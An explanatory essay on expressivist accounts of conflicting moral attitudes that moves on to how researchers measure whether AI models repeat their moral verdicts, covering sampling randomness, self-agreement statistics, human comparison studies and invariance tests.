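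This reply to Schroeder explains more than the others do. Its basic assumption, that "yes" and "no" clash, is hard to object to, and Schroeder also needs an unexplained assumption, about the attitude of being for. However, disapproval plays no part in explaining the contradiction. "Wrong" and "not wrong" clash because assent and dissent do, and they would still clash if "wrong" had no connection with disapproval. A realist could accept the whole explanation of "not" and add that assenting to "stealing is wrong" means believing a moral fact. Incurvati and Schlöder need to show that assent to a moral claim is more than a belief accompanied by a commitment to disapprove. They think their account can also explain why moral judgments motivate people, but they present this as still to be shown.

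### What remains disputed

Philosophers still disagree about whether expressivists can treat a clash between two different attitudes as basic, needing no further explanation. If they can't, expressivists seem to need something like "being for", along with its odd account of belief. Treating the clash as basic gives them more freedom, but they still need rules that cover everything people say with moral words, including sentences that use "if" or "might" and sentences that mix moral and factual claims.

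These accounts all treat "not wrong" as more than the absence of disapproval. An expressivist can therefore agree with a realist that the Monday and Tuesday verdicts contradict each other. A realist would add that one of the verdicts is false whatever anyone's attitudes are. An expressivist who can't say this needs some other reason why a judge should avoid discordant attitudes.

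## What is wrong with conflicting attitudes if they are not beliefs

Suppose a judge has two conflicting attitudes towards the man who read his brother's messages, one expressed by "wrong" and the other by "not wrong". If neither attitude describes the world, expressivists have to explain what is wrong with having both.

Realists also have to explain what is wrong with contradictory beliefs. Baker and Woods point out that people can suppose one thing while believing the opposite, although the two states represent the world in incompatible ways. Contradictory beliefs are probably a fault because beliefs are supposed to show us how things are, and contradictory ones are bound to fail at this. Expressivists can therefore ask what moral attitudes are for, and whether conflicting ones can serve that purpose.

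Another explanation, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is that people with conflicting attitudes are hard to make sense of. If Steve is certain that the United States had a first president, doubts that it was Washington, and doubts that it was anyone else, we can't say what he thinks. Baker and Woods disagree with each other about which explanation is better. But being hard to understand isn't obviously a failing, so expressivists have mostly looked for something that conflicting attitudes prevent people from doing.

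### Plans that get in each other's way

Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats judgments about what to do as plans. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans are useful because we can base further decisions on them. If I plan to visit my brother on Saturday, I can buy a ticket and tell him to expect me. If I also plan to stay at home, I don't know whether to buy the ticket, and anything I do to carry out one plan gets in the way of the other. Merely wanting both to go and to stay is less of a problem, because a want doesn't settle what I will do.

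A plan to resent what the man did and a plan not to resent it likewise cannot both be carried out. But this explains the conflict only if thinking an act "not wrong" is a plan about feelings. Someone who thinks it wrong to read the messages rules out reading them, while someone who thinks it not wrong only leaves the option open. A man with both attitudes could leave the phone alone without acting against either.

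Moreover, Gibbard's hyperplanners have plans for situations they will never face. Conflicting plans for what to do as a Roman general will never stop anybody from doing anything. People don't know which plans they will need, which is a good reason to be consistent in general, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a particular conflict that will never matter.

### Guidance for other people

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early expressivist Charles Stevenson thought that people make moral claims more to influence others than to inform them. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard emphasised that moral discussion helps people coordinate what they do and feel. For example, if everyone expects others to resent anyone reading private messages, people can leave their phones on the table.

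Suppose the man asks the judge for advice beforehand, and the judge answers that reading the messages would be both wrong and not wrong. The man still doesn't know what to do, or what the judge will hold against him. Baker and Woods suggest that a moral sentence commits the speaker to reasoning and behaving in certain ways, and that a speaker who expresses conflicting attitudes makes no clear commitment.

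This explains the fault in the Monday and Tuesday verdicts better than Bratman's point about plans does, because it doesn't require the judge to have had both attitudes at once. If the man hears "not wrong" and his brother hears "wrong", they will have different expectations, and each will think the judge is on his side. An AI model that answers many people separately can cause the same problem without contradicting itself to any of them.

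However, a judge can give clear guidance by announcing one attitude and hiding the other, as one of Williams's officers could keep quiet about a conflicting order, and the two attitudes would still conflict. Baker and Woods partly answer this by saying that attitudes also help people organise their own decisions over time. A judge who hides an attitude from others still can't rely on the two attitudes together.

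A more serious difficulty is that two people who disagree also fail to coordinate, yet neither need be irrational. The need for coordination gives them a reason to talk, but it doesn't explain why it is a fault for one person to have conflicting attitudes.

### Losing by one's own standards

Conflicting preferences can also make people choose things that are worse by their own standards. Suppose someone prefers pizza to curry, curry to soup and soup to pizza, and will pay £1 for any swap they prefer. They start with soup, then pay to swap it for curry, the curry for pizza, and the pizza for soup. They have spent £3 to get back the soup they started with. We can tell that this is a bad outcome without knowing which food is really best.

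Degrees of confidence can be exploitable too. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't might pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 50p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. They would then pay £1.10 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, explains her argument that people lose less to Dutch books as they become less incoherent. Staffel also argues that certain ways of becoming coherent guarantee that a person's degrees of confidence become more accurate.

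Staffel (2019) examined whether such arguments can help expressivists, who need to explain why moral uncertainty should obey the laws of probability. Accuracy arguments seem to need a truth that people's confidence can be close to, so expressivists can't simply borrow them. Betting arguments don't assume moral facts, but nobody can settle a bet on whether the man acted wrongly. Expressivists would do better to look at choices. A judge who pays to have the man punished, and then pays to have him let off, has lost money and achieved nothing.

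People can usually avoid such losses by refusing the last trade, and most of us never meet anyone who tries to exploit us. So the losses seem to be a symptom of the fault rather than the fault itself. The trades show that the person's preferences don't settle what to choose, which is what preferences are for. How easily someone can be exploited is also a poor measure of how well they decide. In a downpour, the person whose confidence adds up to 110% will probably make better decisions than someone who is coherently certain that it is dry.

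### Disapproving of the conflict

Simon Blackburn proposed in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that we disapprove of certain combinations of attitudes. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, explains how this works for "if murder is wrong, then stealing is wrong". On this account, the sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of murder without disapproving of stealing. Someone who accepts the sentence but has that combination of attitudes therefore disapproves of their own state of mind. Blackburn called such a state of mind "fractured".

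In 1988 G. F. Schueler and Crispin Wright both objected that this turns a logical failing into a moral one. A person who refuses to draw an obvious conclusion has reasoned badly, and might be morally admirable. Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that the confusion also makes bad arguments valid. Woods gives this example:

- Murder is wrong.
- It is wrong to disapprove of murder and not disapprove of stealing.
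- So stealing is wrong.

On Blackburn's account, the second premise expresses the same attitude as "if murder is wrong, then stealing is wrong", so the argument should be valid. But suppose a tyrant will shoot hostages unless everyone who disapproves of murder also disapproves of whistling. It might then be wrong to disapprove of murder without disapproving of whistling, but whistling itself would still not be wrong.

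Woods adds that people may not disapprove of being inconsistent. Woods feels no self-loathing at the thought of having inconsistent beliefs, and regards them as a downside that comes with having many beliefs. Someone who writes a long book and apologises for its errors might feel the same. And if disapproval is all that makes a combination of attitudes faulty, someone who disapproves of approving of chickens would have found the same kind of fault in that approval.

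Blackburn's explanation also seems to assume what it should explain. Suppose a judge disapproves of fractured states of mind and also tolerates them. We would want to call this a conflict too, but we can't explain why by appealing to further disapproval if the judge can tolerate that conflict as well.

In 1988 Blackburn replaced the extra disapproval with commitments. On the new account, someone who says that either drinking or driving is wrong is committed to disapproving of one if they rule out disapproving of the other. Woods thinks this avoids van Roojen's objection. Schroeder's objection remains, because Blackburn still has to explain why a commitment to approve of something clashes with a commitment to disapprove of it.

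Blackburn had also argued in 1984 that fractured attitudes can't serve the purposes for which people evaluate things. This practical reason is more promising than the appeal to disapproval, since it applies even to people who don't mind having fractured attitudes. It is also close to what Bratman and Gibbard say about plans and coordination.

### Zangwill's challenge

Nick Zangwill objected in 1992 that someone who both cheers and boos the same thing is in a practical muddle, which isn't a logical failing. Expressivists can accept this if they follow Baker and Woods in treating logical contradiction as a relation between sentences. But in "Non-Cognitivism and Consistency" (2011), Zangwill argued that expressivists would have to accept cognitivism about the norm of consistency, treating "people ought not to have conflicting attitudes" as a claim that describes a fact.

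This is a threat because even after showing that conflicting attitudes frustrate plans, confuse listeners and waste money, expressivists still need to say that people *ought* to avoid such conflicts. If this "ought" only expresses an attitude, a judge who doesn't share the attitude seems free to ignore it. If it states a fact, expressivists have accepted one normative fact, and we may wonder why there aren't moral facts too.

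Zangwill, in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, makes the related argument that if norms are essential to attitudes such as belief, expressivism about these norms "cannot get off the ground". Expressivism does seem to risk circularity here, since it explains norms by attitudes and would then need norms to explain what an attitude is. The risk is especially great for Davidson's explanation, because it identifies attitudes partly by their rational connections. Expressivists can avoid the circularity if they identify attitudes by their causes and effects, as Shiller does with tolerance.

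Shiller's distinction between the clash and the norm against it also gives the best reply to Zangwill's challenge. The clash is a matter of psychology, so expressivists can describe it without an "ought". They can then endorse the norm of consistency and explain what endorsing it involves, such as planning to resolve any conflicts one finds. Bex-Priestley and Gamester, in *Sidestepping the Frege-Geach Problem*, recommend a similar approach to logic, in which expressivists explain what it is to *think* that two moral sentences are inconsistent instead of explaining directly what makes them so.

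A drawback of expressivism is that, on this view, someone who doesn't care about consistency isn't overlooking any independent fact. Walt Whitman, for example, cheerfully admitted in a poem that he contradicted himself. An expressivist can disagree with his attitude and point out how it might harm him, but can't show that he has misdescribed the world. A realist can show that, but will have just as much trouble persuading Whitman to change if he doesn't mind having false beliefs.

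### When ambivalence is fitting

Baker and Woods open their paper with a poem by Catullus that begins "I hate and I love". Catullus writes that he doesn't know how he does both, but he feels it happening and is torn apart. Few readers would tell him to make his attitudes consistent.

Some ambivalent attitudes only appear to conflict. Baker and Woods give the example of Thai food that someone likes for being spicy and dislikes for being painful, even though the pain is part of what makes it spicy. They think the attitudes are discordant only if the person likes and dislikes the food all things considered, or in the same respect. When people say they like and dislike something, we usually assume they mean different aspects of it, or that their feelings alternate.

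Catullus may have been ambivalent in this way. In another poem he explains that Lesbia's betrayal makes him love her more but wish her well less. If she was both charming and faithless, someone who felt only love or only hate would be missing something about her.

The same is true of the man who read his brother's messages. A judge can admire his concern and dislike the intrusion, and she would understand the case less well if she lacked either reaction. If she trained herself to feel only one, she might be less able to recognise a later case where the intrusion was worse or the danger more remote. The practical objections to conflict apply to a judge's verdict on the whole act, because people use that verdict to decide what to do and whom to resent.

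The case is harder to assess if Catullus both loves and hates Lesbia as a whole. He can still decide to leave her, since neither feeling settles what he will do. But if he planned both to leave her and to stay, he could not carry out both plans. How bad it is for moral attitudes to conflict therefore seems to depend on how closely they resemble plans. If they are mostly feelings, as Ayer thought, it is hard to see why a judge should always give one up. A judge has a much better reason to choose between them if they are more like decisions about how to treat people.

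### The consistent but cruel judge

A judge could approve of cruelty to outsiders and apply that standard to every case. The judge's plans wouldn't conflict, nobody could exploit the judge's preferences, and people who heard the verdicts would know what to expect. That predictability might even make the cruelty worse, because it would help people coordinate it.

Expressivists can still say that the judge is mistaken. Many of them accept a deflationary account of truth, on which "it is true that cruelty is wrong" is more or less another way of saying "cruelty is wrong". An expressivist who disapproves of cruelty can therefore call the judge's verdicts false. But Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that this only lets people restate the moral judgments they already make. It doesn't explain what someone means by "I think this is wrong, but I might be mistaken".

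In 1998 Blackburn tried to explain what it is to think that one's own opinion might be mistaken. He admires qualities such as information, sensitivity, imagination, maturity and coherence, and knows that people who lack them often have bad opinions. It would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that his own opinions never came from lacking them. For him, to think that he might be mistaken is, roughly, to think that he might change his mind if he improved in these ways. This also suggests what might be wrong with the cruel judge, who may never have imagined what the victims go through.

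But the judge's attitudes might survive every improvement. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), used this possibility against quasi-realists, expressivists who try to make sense of ordinary talk of moral truth and error. If I would still condemn cruelty however much I improved by my own standards, then on Blackburn's account I can't make sense of the thought that I am mistaken. The cruel judge's approval might be just as stable by the judge's own standards, yet I can call it mistaken because I disagree with it. I would therefore be immune to a kind of error that other people can make, which is the kind of smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. The cruel judge could reason the same way about me.

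Gamester replies that when two reasonable moral outlooks disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is correct, so neither side is specially immune from error. This is plausible when two judges weigh privacy and safety differently, but much less attractive in the case of cruelty, where most people want to say that the cruel judge is simply wrong. Expressivists can deny that the cruel judge's outlook is reasonable, but they will be relying on their own standards.

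In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor proposes that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty. This seems a better answer to Egan, because I can be less than certain of a view even if I expect to keep it however much I improve. Expressivists then have to explain what moral uncertainty is. It can't just be weak disapproval, since someone can be certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong.

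Blackburn's list also suggests how to examine a cruel judge. One can describe what the victims suffer, ask the judge to imagine being one of them, and see whether the judge's verdicts change. If they do, the judge's earlier attitudes probably came from ignorance or a lack of imagination. If they don't, an expressivist can still condemn the verdicts, but only on moral grounds.

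## How to measure whether an AI judge repeats its own verdicts

An AI model might approve of cruelty to outsiders and then condemn it once someone describes what the victims suffer. Before concluding that the description changed the verdict, we need to know how often the verdict changes when we ask the same question again.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. A program called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In a four-token example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the highest-scoring token has an 87% chance of being picked at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2, although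 the scores stay the same.

The model generates each token based on the text so far, including its own earlier tokens, so a small early difference can grow. The answer may end in "not wrong" if it happens to begin with the man's fear for his brother, but in "wrong" if it begins with the brother's privacy.

An AI judge sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that these small differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but that the rest of the answer can then diverge. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that researchers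 at Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as the main source of variation at temperature zero.

Operators can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to make answers exactly repeatable, even with random sampling on, at an average slowdown of about 34%. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that people who run evaluations commonly assume that temperature zero is enough to make answers repeatable.

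Exact repeatability can also hide how close a verdict was. If a model's probabilities are 51% for "wrong" and 49% for "not wrong", a decoder that always picks the more likely word will return "wrong" every time. A tester should use the settings that real users get, and try another that lets both verdicts appear.

### How to calculate self-agreement

The basic procedure is short:

1. Fix the case, the instructions, the answer options and the settings. Record the model version and the date too, which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* treats as part of what one is measuring.
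2. Ask the question many times, in a new conversation each time, so that the model has no access to its earlier verdicts.
3. Record every verdict, including refusals.
4. Calculate how far the verdicts agree.

Suppose the model can blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. In 15 runs, it blames the narrator 12 times and neither 3 times. The simplest measure of self-agreement is the share of runs that give the most common verdict, which is 80%. Another is the chance that two randomly chosen runs agree, which is 66%.

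Normalized entropy measures how widely the verdicts are spread:

NE = −(1/log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs divide evenly among all the options. For the 12 to 3 split:

NE = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) / ln 5 = 0.500 / 1.609 ≈ 0.31

The same split would have an entropy of 0.72 if there were only two possible verdicts, so entropy scores from tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable. Entropy also doesn't reflect what the verdicts mean. A model that switches between blaming the other party and blaming nobody clears the narrator every time, but it can have the same entropy as one that switches between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

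Fifteen runs don't establish much about a single case. If the model blames the narrator in 12 of them, its long-run rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 93%. Even if all 15 verdicts are the same, the model could still give a different one on nearly a fifth of future runs. Averages over hundreds of cases are much more reliable.

Two different judges can also produce the same split of verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* gives the chance of choosing one of two courses, leaving aside the effect of wording, as 1/(1 + e^(−θ/s)). The stance θ, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how strongly the model favours that course, and s measures how much it hedges. A model with a slight leaning (θ = 0.1) that hardly hedges (s = 0.07) will choose the course about 80% of the time, and so will one with a much stronger leaning (θ = 0.5) that hedges a lot (s = 0.36). A tester can tell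 them apart by asking for graded ratings of each course as well as verdicts.

### Why repetition comes before other tests

Suppose a model calls an act wrong on 80% of runs, and rewording the case doesn't change that rate. If a tester asks once about the original case and once about the reworded version, the two verdicts will still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who hadn't repeated the original question would blame the rewording for the difference.

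Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore began by repeating their questions. They gave four models each of their 2,939 everyday dilemmas three times, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.4, and gave each model a random 200 of them 15 times. The models are now several generations old. The table shows how often three identical runs did not all agree and, for comparison, how often verdicts flipped after various changes.

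| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Mean entropy | Flips after small edits | Flips after a change in point of view | Flips after moving the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 0.043 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 0.055 | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 0.093 | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 0.157 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |

Small edits probably had some effect of their own, especially on GPT-4.1, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the average flip rate of 7.5% after such edits as largely noise because it falls within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves. Self-disagreement is the share of dilemmas on which three runs did not all agree, while the flip rate is the share of new verdicts that differed from the most common of the three. If a model's verdicts on a dilemma vary between two options, a fourth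 run of the unedited dilemma would differ from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. The average self-disagreement of 8.3% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of about 3% to 5.5%. The effect of point of view is far too large to be noise by either measure.

Entropy also predicted which verdicts would flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from 14 of the 15 runs and counted flips against the remaining one, so that no verdict was used in both measures. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. They estimated that edits of all kinds would flip 15% to 25% of verdicts at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4.

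Part of this is again due to chance. At an entropy of 0.4, which corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, two runs of the same unedited dilemma would differ about 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would differ only about 3% of the time, so the clear evidence that the edits made a difference comes from the steadier cases.

The verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. In a sample of 1,200 original and edited texts, they asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for it after, or moved the instructions to the system message, where operators usually put standing instructions. Any two of these three protocols produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 repeated itself most reliably of the models, yet moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts on unedited dilemmas. A high rate of self-agreement therefore applies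 only to the prompt the tester used.

When the researchers gave the models the dilemma with no instructions, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This comparison is rougher because another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and its classifications often differed from those of human readers. Changing the protocol also flipped 19.4% of the verdicts from models that reason at length before answering.

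Newer models also vary in their answers. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, on questions about patients whose own behaviour may have made them ill. They ran each version ten times at a temperature of 1. The typical model gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. These figures understate how often the models repeated their verdicts, because the answers were ratings on five- or seven-point scales, and a model can move from "agree" to "somewhat agree" without reversing its verdict.

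### How steady people are

People don't always repeat their moral verdicts either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, to judge six cases about sacrificing one person to save five. They changed the characters' names to make the cases harder to remember. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. More than half the participants reversed at least one verdict.

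Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to rate the cases a third time to see whether the changes lasted, as considered changes of mind should. But participants who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was closely balanced. Some participants seemed to consider fewer features of the patients over time, while others varied without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues think AI developers who learn from people's moral choices should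 follow considered changes of view but ignore changes caused by tiredness.

These rates are similar to those of the less steady AI models. The comparison is rough because the cases and answer scales differ and people may remember their earlier answers. Still, it would be unfair to call an AI judge unfit merely because it sometimes reverses itself on a hard case.

People may not notice when their moral answers are reversed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and that many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. This effect, called choice blindness, is a reason for caution when showing an AI model one of its earlier verdicts and asking whether it still agrees.

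Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it "occasion noise" when one person judges the same case differently because of irrelevant circumstances, such as mood. SADO's *Sentence Noise and Decision Hygiene*, written for defence lawyers in Michigan, applies their work to criminal sentences. Occasion noise is hard to measure in real courts because judges seldom sentence the same defendant twice.

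Differences between judges are easier to measure than one judge's consistency. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett examined a Polish judicial exam in which 232 candidates sentenced the same defendant from the same file. The sentences ranged from a small fine to a long prison term. According to a University of Cambridge article about the research, someone can be the harshest judge in a district without knowing it. Some of the spread may be occasion noise, but we can't tell how much because each candidate sentenced the defendant only once.

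### What inconsistent advice does to users

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice. The advice influenced people more than they realized, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was corrupting its users' moral judgment, and that telling users they were talking to a machine wasn't enough to prevent this.

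Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions about as much as expert advice did, though it had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. The chatbots in these studies are long out of date, but the finding about users may well still hold, and far more people now ask AI models for advice.

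Consistent advice could influence people as much as inconsistent advice, and if it were mistaken, it would mislead them all in the same direction. A new version of a model can also change the advice that everyone receives. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, published in December 2025, examines whether ChatGPT's moral leaning changed between two versions. Repeating a question to only one version would not reveal such a change.

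### Whether the judge is a run, a model or a system

Suppose two men, in identical circumstances, each read his own brother's messages, and each asks the same AI model whether he acted wrongly. The model answers yes to one and no to the other. Whether any judge has been inconsistent depends on what we count as the judge.

If each run is a separate judge, the men consulted two judges who disagreed, and neither contradicted itself. Hosseini and colleagues treated each run as one participant, to match the human studies they were copying. But they based their main statistics on each model's average, because ten nearly identical answers from one model are not ten independent opinions. That reasoning seems right, and it counts against treating the runs as separate judges.

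Alternatively, the judge might be the model with its whole distribution of verdicts. If it returns "wrong" on about 80% of runs both this month and next, it has a stable leaning. This is more like being 80% confident that the act was wrong than like believing both that it was wrong and that it wasn't, which would mean accepting both verdicts at once.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because a person who is 80% confident can tell both men that they probably acted wrongly, whereas the model tells one man "wrong" and the other "not wrong", perhaps without any sign of doubt. Picking a verdict at random can also make the model less accurate. If it is well calibrated, so that acts it calls wrong on 80% of runs really are wrong 80% of the time, always giving the likelier verdict would be right in 80% of such cases, while sampling would be right in only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²).

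The third candidate is the deployed system, which includes the decoder, the instructions and any later updates. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model isn't inherently random, because the same model can run with a decoder that samples or with one that doesn't. The company that operates the system chooses the decoder. If it chooses one that samples, it allows the two men to receive opposite verdicts, even though it could prevent most such cases without changing the model.

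For the two men, the system is the judge that matters. If the verdict is only advice, one of them has received bad advice, and what the other man heard makes little difference to him. If the verdict decides who loses a job, the man who is fired can also complain that the other did exactly the same thing and kept his job. Giving everyone the more likely verdict would remove that complaint, but if that verdict is to fire them and it is mistaken, both men would lose their jobs unjustly.

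### When a judge may choose at random

Chance is sometimes a fair way to decide. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery gives them equal chances, and Sophie might reasonably toss a coin if nothing favours either child. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, most of the models preferred a lottery when one patient's habits may have damaged their kidneys and the other patient had no such habits. Models with reasoning on gave the kidney to the patient without those habits 9.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% for people.

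"Decide randomly" was one of the options, and most of these models chose it nearly every time, so their verdicts were consistent. A model that named one patient on half its runs and the other patient on the rest might produce the same allocations, but each answer would imply that one patient had the better claim.

A random choice between duties therefore seems proper only if the duties are tied, the chances are equal, and the judge says it is choosing at random. A split of 80 to 20 gives one side four times the chance of the other, so it isn't a fair lottery. A tie between two acts also doesn't justify a random verdict on either of them. A judge who thinks Sophie may save either child should call both choices "not wrong" every time. Whether two duties are tied is itself a moral question, and most people in the kidney study apparently saw no tie.

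Realists can object to the opposite verdicts without deciding whether one judge or two gave them. If the two men's cases are the same and have a right answer, one of them was told something false. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who changes a verdict without a reason to two equally competent people who disagree. If nothing shows which verdict is more reliable, we have grounds to doubt both. An 80/20 split gives some reason to prefer the more common verdict, but only if the model is right more often than wrong about cases of that kind.

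For constructivists who tie correctness to the judge's own standpoint, it matters whether the judge is a single run or the model. If each run has its own standpoint, made up of whatever considerations it happens to raise, both verdicts might be correct. But a standpoint that lasts for one answer hardly seems able to include the deep and central values that Street's account requires. If the standpoint belongs to the model, at least one verdict doesn't follow from it, and neither does if the model's values are evenly balanced. The 80/20 split doesn't show which verdict the model's deeper values support, because the split may depend on how the tester worded the question.

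Expressivists would look for one judge with discordant attitudes, and may not find one. No single run has both attitudes, and it is doubtful whether a tendency to produce two different sentences amounts to having either. Expressivists can still object to the system on practical grounds, since the two men can't tell from its verdicts how other people will treat them. A lottery that everyone knows about causes less of this trouble because people can plan around known odds, but these men don't know there was a lottery.

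## How to test whether verdicts survive changes that should not matter

An invariance test changes a detail that the tester considers morally irrelevant, such as a name or the order of the answers, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. The two men who received opposite verdicts could complain because nobody could point to a difference between their cases, but most pairs of cases do differ, so the tester has to judge whether the difference matters. If the tester is wrong, the test will penalise judges for noticing something morally relevant.

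### Which differences are irrelevant

R. M. Hare called the demand to treat like cases alike "universalizability". It applies to cases that share all the properties one can describe without naming a particular person or place. A judge can excuse Tom for reading his brother's messages because he was afraid, but not because he is Tom. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) presented this as a thesis of logic and held that no substantive moral conclusion follows from it. A judge who excused every red-haired man and condemned everybody else would not violate it. To criticise that judge, we need the moral premise that hair colour doesn't matter.

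Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar (2012) use the term "moral consistency reasoning" for the way people apply the demand in practice. When someone notices that they reacted differently to two similar cases, they look for a morally relevant difference. If they can't find one, they revise one of the reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents this as an optimistic view, on which people are well equipped to resolve conflicts between quick emotional responses and slower thinking. But they still have to decide which differences are relevant and which reaction to revise. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2020) says that most philosophers who reason from cases aren't very explicit about how they do this.

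Suppose a tester turns the brother into a colleague, and the judge's verdict changes from "not wrong" to "wrong". A tester who thinks kinship is irrelevant will record a failure. But if people may do things to look after family that they may not do for colleagues, the judge was right to change the verdict and would have been wrong to keep it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists things known to shift people's moral judgments, including relationships, how directly someone acts on the victim, and how a story describes the outcome, and few people would call all of these irrelevant.

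The test in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) depends on a more disputed assumption. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer and left it badly injured. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver agrees. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and to "Will you stop your friend?" lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. They tested eight models on 218 scenarios and found it in 6% to 55% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

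Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who agrees might refuse to order the killing but not feel obliged to prevent it. The friend's decision may also deserve some respect. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of their scenarios because a model might defer to them, but they allowed hospital ethics committees, which a judge might reasonably hesitate to overrule. They say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better, in which case some of the answers they count as biased may be sound.

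### Rewording the case

In a paraphrase test, the tester rewrites a case without changing its facts and counts how often the verdict stays the same. The test is invalid if the rewrite adds or removes a fact, or if it changes what a reader infers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledged that changing the point of view can do the latter. The tester also has to know how often the verdict changes when the same text is judged again.

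An early attempt, *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), compared the reasons behind answers instead of the verdicts. It used a language model to write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and put them to 11 models that are now long out of date. It then summed up each answer as a rule of thumb and measured how close the rules were in meaning. The highest score was 0.681, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

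This doesn't mean that 32% of verdicts changed. Two answers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and some of the questions, such as when it is worth fighting a losing battle, have no yes-or-no answer. An early version of the work, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), applied a similar score to the paraphrased questions themselves, which got only 0.86 although they were all supposed to mean the same thing. The best model's answers scored 0.681 in that version too, so nearly half of the apparent inconsistency may have come from the measure. The two versions also differ on whether GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5.

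Newer models seem much steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Ten base scenarios came in two wordings. At either setting, each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of these pairs, reported as 90% to 100% agreement.

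With only ten pairs, a model that gives the same verdict on both cases in all ten could still change its verdict on about a quarter of similar pairs. The single failures could also be noise, since in some configurations the verdict varied between identical runs on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios. Many of the scenarios also follow famous examples that were almost certainly in the models' training data.

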